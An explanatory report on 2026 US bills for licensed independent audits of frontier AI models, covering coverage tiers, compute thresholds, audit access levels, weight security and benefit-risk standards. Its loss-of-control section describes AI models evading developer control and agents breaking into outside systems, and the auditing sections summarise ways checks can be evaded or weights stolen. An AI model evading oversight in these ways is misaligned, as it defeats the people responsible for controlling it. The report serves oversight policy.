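# Independent audits of the most powerful AI models before release, the licensing of auditors, and the US Department of Commerce

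## What a pre-release audit is and how Congress came to consider one

In a pre-release audit of an artificial intelligence model, people from outside the company that built the model inspect it and the company's precautions around it before the public gets access. No US federal statute requires such an audit, even for the most powerful systems, called frontier models. In 2026, though, members of Congress introduced several proposals for outside inspection, most of which would put the Department of Commerce in charge.

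The proposals differ on when checks would take place. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two versions: the July text, which its sponsors introduced on 23 July, and an update that one of them began publishing in November. Under the July text, licensed outsiders would report on the largest developers at least every six months, regardless of what those companies were releasing. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill from about 1 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft from the same week, would place government staff inside the companies to test models before any use, even internal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. None of them was law on 6 December 2026.

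### From training to release

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The weights start out random. In training, the company runs vast amounts of text and other data through the model on thousands of specialized chips, and software repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the data a little better each time. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions, use software tools and refuse certain requests. The July text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting both stages of training.

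A company's employees usually use a model before its release, and may have it for weeks or months. They write code with it, run experiments on it, and sometimes leave it working for hours as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions on a computer without a person approving each step. At release, the company either sells access over the internet, keeping the weights on its own machines, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. It can later switch off online access, but it can't recall weights that others have already copied.

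Outside inspectors could examine a model at any of these stages. During training, they could test saved copies, though the results may go out of date as the weights change. They could test the finished model before employees start relying on it, or just before release, when the safeguards meant for customers are in place and the model is close to the final product. After release, they could study how customers used it, which would provide the best evidence but would also take the longest to get.

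Most of the argument is over how early the law should apply. In a letter of 16 September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the Senate to require more examination of models before companies deploy them, internally as well as externally (ARI, 2026). Legal definitions of "deployment" often exclude internal use. The bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, for example, defines deployment as giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. Under that definition, a rule that applied only at deployment would not cover internal use.

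The July text similarly defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes sharing a model mainly so that someone else can develop or evaluate it, so a company that shares its model with outside testers has not released it under this definition. Other provisions cover internal use. Large developers would send Commerce a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and the licensed auditors' duties would extend to internal use.

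The July text requires a developer to publish a report on a new model before or at the same time as releasing it, but nobody outside the company has to approve the report first. The report must include the results of the developer's own risk assessments and the extent of third parties' involvement in them. A significant change to a model already on the market, such as a new feature or the publication of its weights, can require a new report.

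### Testing, auditing and licensing

People use "audit" for half a dozen activities, and the bills treat them very differently. Suppose an invented company, Fennimore, has just finished training a model and wants to sell access to it in the spring.

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Fennimore's own staff or outside testers might give the company's model a mock corporate network with a hidden flaw and count how often it breaks in. If it succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, that result shows how the model performed under those conditions, but someone still has to decide whether 30 is too many.

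Now suppose Fennimore has published a frontier AI framework, a document setting out how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework commits Fennimore to running the break-in test on every new model and adding safeguards whenever the success rate passes 20 percent. A compliance auditor would read the test logs, interview the people responsible and check that the safeguards were added. If they were, Fennimore would pass, even if 20 percent were a recklessly high threshold, because the auditor checks only whether the company did what its framework and the law require. The July text would require large developers to hire a third party for a compliance audit every year.

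In an adequacy assessment, the outsider judges whether the threshold and the safeguards are good enough. The outsider may conclude that Fennimore followed its framework exactly and still left too much risk. This is a much harder judgment, and two competent assessors would probably disagree about it more often than about a missing test log.

The July text assigns the audit to an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses for this purpose. Only the very largest developers would have to hire one.

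An auditor can be both accredited and licensed. An accrediting body examines the firm Fennimore wants to hire and formally finds it competent and impartial. A license is the government's permission to do audits that the law requires, and the government can take it away. A firm could be accredited but not licensed. Under the July text, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. The yearly compliance auditor would have to demonstrate competence but would not need a federal license.

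If the model itself must be licensed, Fennimore cannot launch it in the spring without permission. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime of this kind, and in effect a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. If only auditors need licenses, Fennimore can launch even after an auditor writes a damning report, unless the government uses a separate power to stop it.

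One provision of the July text is a registration requirement that looks like a model license. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at Commerce. Fennimore would list its owners, addresses and contact people in that statement, but would not have to prove anything about the model's safety.

### What "security" covers

Sponsors and companies talk about AI "security" and "safety" almost interchangeably, and in these proposals the words cover three rather different worries.

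One is theft, because anyone who copies Fennimore's weights can run the model without the monitoring that Fennimore applies to paying customers. The July text therefore requires a developer's framework to cover protecting nonpublic weights against unauthorized modification or transfer. It also counts unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened.

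Another is misuse, in which a person with bad intentions uses the model to get help, not publicly available, with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.

The last is loss of control, where the model itself causes the harm. The July text lists cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, and a model's evasion of control by its developer or user. Concern grew during 2026 as companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, sought to add language on containing models after one such incident, which involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

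For misuse and loss of control, the July text covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A chatbot's bad medical advice to one patient falls well below that threshold. Theft and loss of control can both happen before the company releases the model. That is the best argument for inspecting a model before the company uses it internally, since an inspection on launch day does little to address these earlier risks.

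### The bills, 2024 to 2026

A discussion draft is text that members of Congress circulate for comment. Once a member introduces a bill, it goes to a committee, which may amend it and vote on it in a session called a markup. Both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of a two-year Congress, and the current Congress ends in January 2027.

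In December 2024 Sen. Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created a review office in Commerce. The bill lapsed within weeks. Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced their bill in September 2025. In September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that same month, as *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

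The House effort began with the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It already had a section on IVO audits, and it would have displaced state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they turned one part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats as sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the update, though Trahan has said the two are still talking.

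Sen. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act around the start of December. The same week, Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one of the three current proposals with formal backing from both parties.

### What OpenAI endorsed

In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, backed part of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, had expressed support at a roundtable with lawmakers in Washington. OpenAI had supported state AI legislation before, but never a federal mandate for third-party assessment.

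Lehane's endorsement of the FRONTIER Act on OpenAI's behalf was limited to the requirement that the largest developers submit to independent assessment. Sina Finance's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026) likewise reports that Lehane told the sponsors the company could support the IVO mechanism. The bill then before Congress was the July text, which required recurring assessments of a developer's risk management but did not require a release to wait for the assessor. OpenAI's support for that mechanism is not evidence that it supported the November update or the MONITOR Act, neither of which existed yet.

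A few days earlier, however, OpenAI had asked for stricter rules on timing. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists independent assessment among the company's requests, alongside testing protocols, incident reporting and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". Such a gate would hold back a release until certain tests were complete, but a law could require the tests and still let the company, rather than an outsider, run them and judge the results.

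## Which developers and models are covered, and when an audit is due

The outside assessments that OpenAI endorsed would apply only to the largest developers. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, sorts companies into three tiers. A company's tier determines whether outsiders inspect it and how often they report. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a company in a higher tier also has all the duties of the tiers below it.

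| Tier in the July text | Who belongs to it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | A published frontier AI framework; a yearly compliance audit; registration with Commerce; regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
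| Very large | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over 36 months | A licensed IVO that assesses the developer continuously and reports at least every six months |

The lowest tier has no revenue test, so a university or a start-up without customers could enter it by training one large enough model. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. It would not have to write a frontier AI framework. However, the public report on a new model must describe the catastrophic risk assessments carried out under the developer's framework, so a developer without one could apparently leave that part empty.

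To fall in either of the upper two tiers, a company must meet both money tests. On the first day of each month, it adds up its own and its affiliates' figures for the previous 36 months. The spending figure covers developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, regardless of accounting treatment, so a company couldn't lower it by spreading a cost over several years. The definition does not list the cost of running finished models for customers.

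Counting affiliates is meant to stop a rich parent company from housing its AI lab in a subsidiary with few sales. But the definition, probably by accident, leaves out a parent that owns the lab directly, because read literally it covers only companies that control one another through an intermediary.

### Counting to 10^26

The compute test counts simple arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications. Engineers usually estimate the total for a model as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token, with about two used to produce a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weight.

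Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 1.05 × 10^26

That is 5 percent over the threshold. With 33 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.9 × 10^25, or 1 percent under it. A model trained on 33 trillion tokens could still cross the threshold later, because the July text also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts its weights to favor whatever worked. Slightly more than 10^24 operations of this further training, about 1 percent of the original run, would put it over.

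Many models now use only some of their parameters to process each token, and the formula should count only those. For example, a model with 2 trillion parameters might use 100 billion of them on any one token. The estimate for the same 35 trillion tokens would then be 2.1 × 10^25, about a fifth of the threshold, even though this model has four times as many parameters as the one above.

A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one. The July definition does not mention the computing used to produce those answers, so the small model could gain much of the large one's skill and still stay below the computing threshold. It would then not be a frontier model, and its release would not require a public report.

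It is unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer. Suppose a start-up downloads published weights that took 1.05 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes them for a few thousand dollars. The result appears to be a frontier model, because the count includes the original training run. But the definition of a frontier developer covers an entity that trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and the start-up itself used very little. The more natural reading excludes the start-up, but the wording is ambiguous.

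The Under Secretary would review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation, but only Congress could lower them. Any increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. This one-way power is hard to defend under the bill's own criteria, under which the thresholds should cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Cheaper hardware may be a reason to raise a threshold, since more companies would cross it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it because they let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations.

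### Three invented companies

Suppose Ardley, Bexcombe and Corran have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The figures cover the past 36 months and include affiliates.

Ardley has earned $40 million in revenue and spent $3 billion on AI development. Its spending is three times what the "large" tier requires, but its revenue is $10 million short, so it stays in the lowest tier. It would have to file reports on its releases and incidents, but would not need a framework, registration or any kind of audit.

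Bexcombe, with $2 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending, is a large developer, so it would publish a framework and hire a compliance auditor every year. Corran, with $6 billion in revenue and $11 billion in AI spending, is a very large developer, so it would also need an IVO. No licensed assessor would judge whether Bexcombe's safeguards are good enough, even though it spends more on AI than Corran does.

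There is a case for exempting Ardley, because revenue is a rough measure of how many people use a company's products, and criminals have fewer chances to misuse a model with few users. A revenue floor also spares young companies some paperwork. The Secretary of Commerce could still issue an emergency order against Ardley, as against any frontier developer. If Ardley's 36-month revenue passed $50 million, it would become a large developer at the next monthly count. It would then have up to 90 days, or until a year after the law's enactment if that came later, to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

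But the paperwork argument is weak for a company that has spent $3 billion. The argument about users leaves out theft and loss of control, which can happen even if a company has no customers. A company that spends billions and sells almost nothing may well be keeping its best models in-house, where the public can't see what goes wrong. This is a flaw in a bill meant to cover internal use. Congress could fix it by letting spending alone put a company in the "large" tier, perhaps above $1 billion.

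### Coverage in the other texts

The gap was wider in the June discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which the Office of Lori Trahan published. The draft's only test besides compute was revenue in the previous calendar year. A company needed more than $50 million to count as a frontier developer and more than $500 million to count as a large one. Ardley made only $40 million in three years, so it would have had none of a frontier developer's duties. Bexcombe would have counted as large only if more than $500 million of its $2 billion had come in during the previous calendar year.

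State laws do not have that lower floor. They apply a revenue test only to large frontier developers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out. The July text adopted the same structure for its lowest tier and added the spending tests above it. The sponsors made these changes during what Capitol Releases describes as seven weeks of stakeholder feedback.

The newer proposals, including Trahan's November update of the FRONTIER Act, do not necessarily use these figures. Schiff's 3 December announcement of the MONITOR Act, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill's subject as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". This roughly indicates which companies Schiff has in mind, but a borderline company would need a legal definition to know whether the bill covered it.

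The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November, before their discussion draft. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), refers to "frontier labs" and "frontier models" but gives no compute, revenue or spending threshold. In it, Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text from experts and the relevant committees.

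### How often an audit would come due

Under the July text, Bexcombe's auditor would report once a year on whether the company had followed its framework. Corran would have the same audit and at least two IVO reports a year. The June draft combined the two jobs in a single "audit and assessment", in which an IVO checked compliance with the law and judged whether the developer's measures were adequate.

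The July text allows at most six months between IVO reports. Within that limit, the IVO would set the schedule based on how severe the developer's risks were and how fast they were changing. It would continue its work between reports, with access on request to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. If it concluded that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, for instance because a model had shown new abilities, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report to Commerce and the developer. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, including after a critical safety incident.

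The first IVO reports could take more than two years to arrive. If the July text had become law on 23 July 2026, the day its sponsors introduced it, Commerce would have had until 19 January 2027 to write the licensing rules. If, in July 2027, Commerce had then licensed the first IVO with room for a client, Corran would have had until July 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not have come before January 2029. Corran would have had to hire its ordinary compliance auditor by July 2027.

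A fixed schedule also allows a developer to sell a new model for months before an auditor reports on it. If Corran released a model two weeks after an IVO report, it could sell that model for more than five months before the next scheduled report. The IVO might notice a problem sooner, but the schedule would not require Corran to delay the release. Bexcombe, with only a yearly audit, could sell a new model for most of a year before its auditor reported.

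A check before each release, as in the MONITOR Act, happens while the result can still change the decision to launch. It costs more for companies that release often, and the examiners have to work against a launch date that the company badly wants to keep. It can also miss slower problems, such as a safety team that has lost half its staff since the last launch, which an examiner who returns every few months is better placed to see. The July schedule seems reasonable for judging how a company is run, but it's a poor way to catch a dangerous model before release.

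### When an updated model counts as new

Developers change their models frequently, often without renaming them, so the July text applies the reporting duty to new models and to any "substantial modification" of an existing one. It defines this as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, where the change makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are adding a fine-tuning capability, publishing model weights, and adding a new feature.

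If Corran sold access to a model through a chat window, a new color scheme would not count. Letting customers fine-tune the model probably would, because a customer could use fine-tuning to remove its refusals. Publishing the weights would count for a similar reason. A tool that lets the model operate a web browser is a new feature, but it would count only if it created enough risk to need an assessment.

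The definition of a substantial change is partly circular. A change is substantial if it calls for a risk assessment, so someone has to consider the risk before deciding whether to assess it. At first the developer would make that decision, and a large developer's framework must describe how. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set criteria, which would limit companies' freedom to decide in their own favor.

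A harder case is an update that changes only the model's weights. Suppose Corran gives its model another three months of reinforcement learning, which makes it far better at breaking into computers, and then releases it in the same chat window under the same name. The definition covers changes in deployment, and the deployment looks the same. Corran might have to report on the updated model as a new one, but the July text does not define "new". The Under Secretary's criteria should cover this case explicitly, because further training can add more danger than most new features.

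Under the July text, misjudging what counts as a substantial modification has limited consequences. Such a modification requires a new public report, and for a very large developer it gives the Under Secretary one of several grounds for ordering an extra assessment. It does not automatically trigger an audit. (The separate term "material modification" means a significant change to the developer's framework, which a large developer must justify publicly within 30 days.) Where a law requires approval before release, the same kind of definition would determine which updates have to wait. Companies might put off small fixes, including safety fixes, if the definition were too broad, or could get one version approved and keep training it if the definition were too narrow.

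### Internal use and release gates

The July text covers internal use in all three tiers, but some tiers face stricter requirements than others. Any frontier developer that reports an incident must say whether it involved a model in internal use, and an emergency order could restrict that use. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, so the yearly auditor would check whether it followed that process. Only a very large developer would have an outsider judge whether its precautions for internal use were adequate. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the June draft also required frameworks to address internal use.

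None of this would stop employees from using a model before an outsider had examined it. The SAFE AI Act draft goes furthest on this point, requiring government testing before any use. Maloy took a milder position in the announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, saying that companies should show they have done the necessary work "before those systems go into wide use". The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would not by itself affect a model used only inside the company.

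The July text contains no release gate, so only an emergency order could stop Corran from launching a model. Like the June draft, it would let a developer publish its report on a new model on the day of release. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft both contain a gate. Trahan could have changed this part of the July text in the November update of the FRONTIER Act, so only the update's own provisions can show whether it contains a gate.

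## What auditors examine and the standard they apply

Corran, the invented very large developer, would have both a yearly compliance auditor and an IVO. Because the July text contains no release gate, their influence on Corran would depend mostly on what they could find out and how firmly they could state their findings. A financial auditor would recognize much of their work, but would be less familiar with testing a model that may be able to break into computers and deciding how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable.

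### Agreeing on the scope

An auditor starts with a list of what the developer runs and uses it to write a plan, which states the models, risks and period to examine and what would count as a failure. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives specifies some of this in advance. The yearly auditor would check compliance with the framework and examine Corran's internal controls. The IVO would judge the framework itself, Corran's governance, and how Corran monitors risks and tries to reduce them.

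The audit plan can easily cover the wrong systems. Corran might have a public model, a stronger research model, a version with looser safeguards for one big customer, and internal tools with broad permissions. An auditor could correctly find that the public model is well controlled and never see the research model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "portfolio blindness" and recommends auditing the company as a whole and letting auditors widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

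They would also cover more kinds of harm than the July text does, including emotional dependence on chatbots and help with self-harm. If an IVO noticed such problems at Corran, they would fall outside its statutory duties unless they could lead to a catastrophe.

### Access and what it can support

The auditor then needs access to the model. With black-box access, it sends inputs and reads the outputs, much as a customer does. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access covers the whole model, including its weights. Auditors also need access to the company's records and staff.

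Under the July text, the yearly auditor and the IVO would have much the same right of access, and each could demand only what is reasonably necessary for its work. Corran could make the yearly auditor read documents on Corran's premises and forbid it to copy them or take notes. Corran could restrict the IVO only through reasonable rules narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO would have to report any material limit on its access. The yearly auditor would have to describe the information it reviewed, but the bill does not explicitly require it to list what Corran withheld.

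The two sides will probably disagree about what "reasonably necessary" means. Corran might argue that an IVO can do its job without access to the weights. Brundage and colleagues think an auditor should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, and that there should be a quick way to settle disputes. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

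| Level | Typical access and time | Example of a supportable conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to one system and a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between paperwork and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
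| AAL-2, moderate | Months; gray-box access to key systems, internal safety documents, interviews across the company | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access and continuous monitoring | The company has hidden no training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
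| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks, surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

A high level means the auditor is confident in its conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the company is dangerous. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company tells it on trust. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, among the first audits at this level. METR reviewed a report by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

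The January 2026 paper recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It said AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. The July text does not use these levels. It gives the IVO rights that resemble AAL-3, including the right to work continuously and to access almost anything relevant on request, but these rights are of limited use until someone builds the tools to check that material.

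Money is a smaller obstacle, at least for Corran. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. Corran spends an average of $3.7 billion a year on AI, so a $5 million audit would add about 0.14 percent to that spending.

### Reading the records and interviewing staff

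The auditor now collects Corran's framework, test results, incident reports, records of release decisions and any safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough). It should use these to list the company's claims, and match each one to evidence or mark it as unsupported.

Suppose Corran's framework says the safety team must approve a model before employees can use it. The auditor finds a signed approval but can't tell whether someone wrote it before the launch or just before the audit. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late without records made at the time. This seems right. The July text would make Corran and its IVO keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years, but keeping them helps little if nobody recorded the original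 decision. The Under Secretary could fix this in the rules for frameworks by requiring automatically timestamped logs of tests and approvals.

Missing records are harder to detect than late ones. One check is compute accounting, in which the auditor compares what the company's chips could have done with what the company says they did. If Corran ran 50,000 chips for 100 days, and each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the total would be:

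50,000 × (4 × 10^14) × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10^26

If Corran's declared training runs add up to 1.05 × 10^26, the auditor has to account for the other 6.8 × 10^25. All of it might have gone to serving customers and failed experiments, or to an undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues warn that compute accounting is technically hard, and that auditors at the lower levels will mostly have to trust the company's figures.

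Interviews help to show whether people follow the documents. The auditor uses an organization chart to pick people from several teams and asks them how the last release decision was actually made. The interviews should give the auditor an account of how the company works and some leads to check, such as an engineer's remark that the safety team had two days for a review that the framework describes as thorough.

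But staff may have rehearsed their answers or worry about their jobs. The IVO's right of access would at least let it choose whom to interview rather than accept management's list. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues also want protected channels, and even bounties, for whistleblowers.

### Checking the security of the weights

The auditor also needs to know who could steal Corran's weights. The auditor starts by mapping every copy and everyone who can reach one, and should end by judging which kinds of attackers the company could keep out. The usual terms for this come from RAND (2024). RAND, a nonprofit research organization, consulted about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SLs), each of which includes the measures in the levels before it.

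| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
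| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

Hardware limits on outgoing data work because the weights are so large. The 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier compute example would take up about a terabyte at two bytes per weight. If the hardware let only one megabyte a second leave the machines, a thief would need nearly 12 days to copy the model over that connection, which gives the security team time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others expected them to fail and to get in the way of normal work.

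The auditor's most likely mistake is to inspect only the best-defended copy of the model. Corran could meet every SL4 measure in its main data center and still lose its model if someone steals a forgotten copy from a research server. Strong defenses against hacking also don't stop a bribed employee from handing the model over.

RAND did not intend the levels as a compliance standard, and its experts agreed much less about SL4 and SL5 than about the lower levels, so an auditor can't assign a level just by counting measures. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 draft, begins to turn that level into requirements for data centers.

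The July text's security requirement for frameworks covers nonpublic weights but not the research methods behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such methods. An employee can give away some methods in a short conversation, which is easier than smuggling out a terabyte of weights. A thief would still need chips and data to use stolen methods, so it is reasonable to protect the weights first, but an IVO judging Corran's defenses should probably look at both.

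### Testing the model and its safeguards

For the technical tests, the auditor needs both the model customers will get and a version without the safeguards. Testing the version without them shows what someone could do if the safeguards failed, and attacking the customer version shows how well the safeguards hold up. The auditor should tie each result to a particular model, set of tools and amount of effort.

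At AAL-2 the auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests. Suppose Corran's framework has the same break-in test and 20 percent threshold as Fennimore's. Corran reports 12 successes in 100 attempts, and the auditor gets 31. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the auditor has to find out what differed. Perhaps Corran gave the model less time, or tested an earlier version. If the auditor had seen only Corran's summary, Corran would have passed, because 12 percent is below the threshold.

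Corran might also change the system after the test. It could keep the same weights but add a web browser, relax a filter or send some users to a different model, and the auditor's results might no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors at AAL-2 to verify that the system they tested is the one customers use, and they want certificates to lapse automatically when an important assumption fails. They also say that companies should not train on an auditor's test questions without the auditor's consent. Even careful tests can miss dangerous abilities, so when tests find none, the auditor has to weigh that result alongside its other evidence.

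Under the July text, an organization applying to become an IVO would propose its own benchmarks and methods, subject to the government's minimum requirements. The text does not prescribe particular tests.

### Reaching a finding and publishing it

Judging the evidence requires more discretion than the other steps. The yearly auditor would have to say whether Corran "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The IVO would have to identify any failure to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level and recommend corrections. Both reports would need a signature from the person in charge.

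A good report also states how sure the auditor is and why. Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor with the same access to repeat the main steps. They would also let the company correct factual errors in a draft, with its objections kept on record. This review protects Corran from mistakes, but it also creates an opportunity to soften the wording.

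Under the July text, the IVO would send its finished report to Commerce and Corran at the same time, so Corran couldn't withhold an unfavorable one. Corran would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it would respond to any recommended corrections, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Corran would have to send Commerce its own account, including the IVO's opinion of the response.

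By the same deadline, Corran would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report. It could remove only what was reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security, public safety, privacy or its "risk-prevention mechanisms", and it would have to describe and justify what it removed. The last exception could still be abused, because it could cover nearly everything a reader would want to know about a failed safeguard. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review an overbroad redaction. Journalists and researchers would have no such right, and the bill exempts the reports from public records requests.

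The rules for the yearly compliance report are looser, and they contradict each other. One provision has the developer send Commerce a redacted copy and give it redacted access on request, while another requires the developer to send Commerce an unredacted copy of any publication it redacts. The research institute AVERI, where Brundage works, wanted the sponsors to clarify some of the auditing provisions, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. This contradiction would be a good place to start, since Commerce can't check a compliance auditor's work from a heavily redacted report.

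### When benefits "outweigh" a catastrophe

The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks might stop a company like Bexcombe, which would have no IVO, from passing its compliance audit with a reckless threshold. But it is unclear whether the Under Secretary could use those requirements to set how strict a threshold must be, or only to require that a company have one.

Under the July text, the IVO would also judge whether Corran had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", a test that does not depend on the company's promises. Corran would meet it if its precautions were adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes this test as the benchmark for IVO assessments.

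Take a simple case. Corran's new model will bring $2 billion in benefits over the next year. The only catastrophe to worry about is an attack that would kill 10,000 people and do $80 billion in damage. At $12 million per life, in the range that US agencies use for safety rules, the total loss would be $200 billion. The benefits outweigh the risk if:

probability × $200 billion < $2 billion

The model therefore passes if the chance of the attack is below 1 percent. An IVO that puts the chance at 0.5 percent finds an expected loss of $1 billion, and Corran passes. Another IVO, looking at the same evidence, puts the chance at 2 percent. The expected loss is then $4 billion, and Corran fails.

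Probably no one could show which IVO was right. Suppose similar models had run for a combined 100 years without such an attack. The chance of a record that clean would be about 61 percent if the true risk were 0.5 percent a year, and about 13 percent if it were 2 percent. The record is therefore some evidence for the lower figure, but not enough to settle the matter, and the new model may be much more capable than the old ones.

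The benefits are nearly as hard to measure. The July text does not specify a time period or whether to count all of a model's benefits or only the extra ones. If only the extra benefits count and a rival already sells a model almost as good, the public might lose only $200 million by going without Corran's. The break-even probability would then fall to 0.1 percent, and Corran would fail on both IVOs' estimates.

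The standard would be a problem even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Suppose the chance really is 0.5 percent, and a $50 million safeguard would cut it to 0.1 percent. The safeguard would reduce the expected loss by $800 million, 16 times its cost. But the model passes without it, so the IVO could not call it necessary under this standard. Under a better rule, the IVO would also consider whether each available precaution is worth its cost, as courts often do in American negligence cases.

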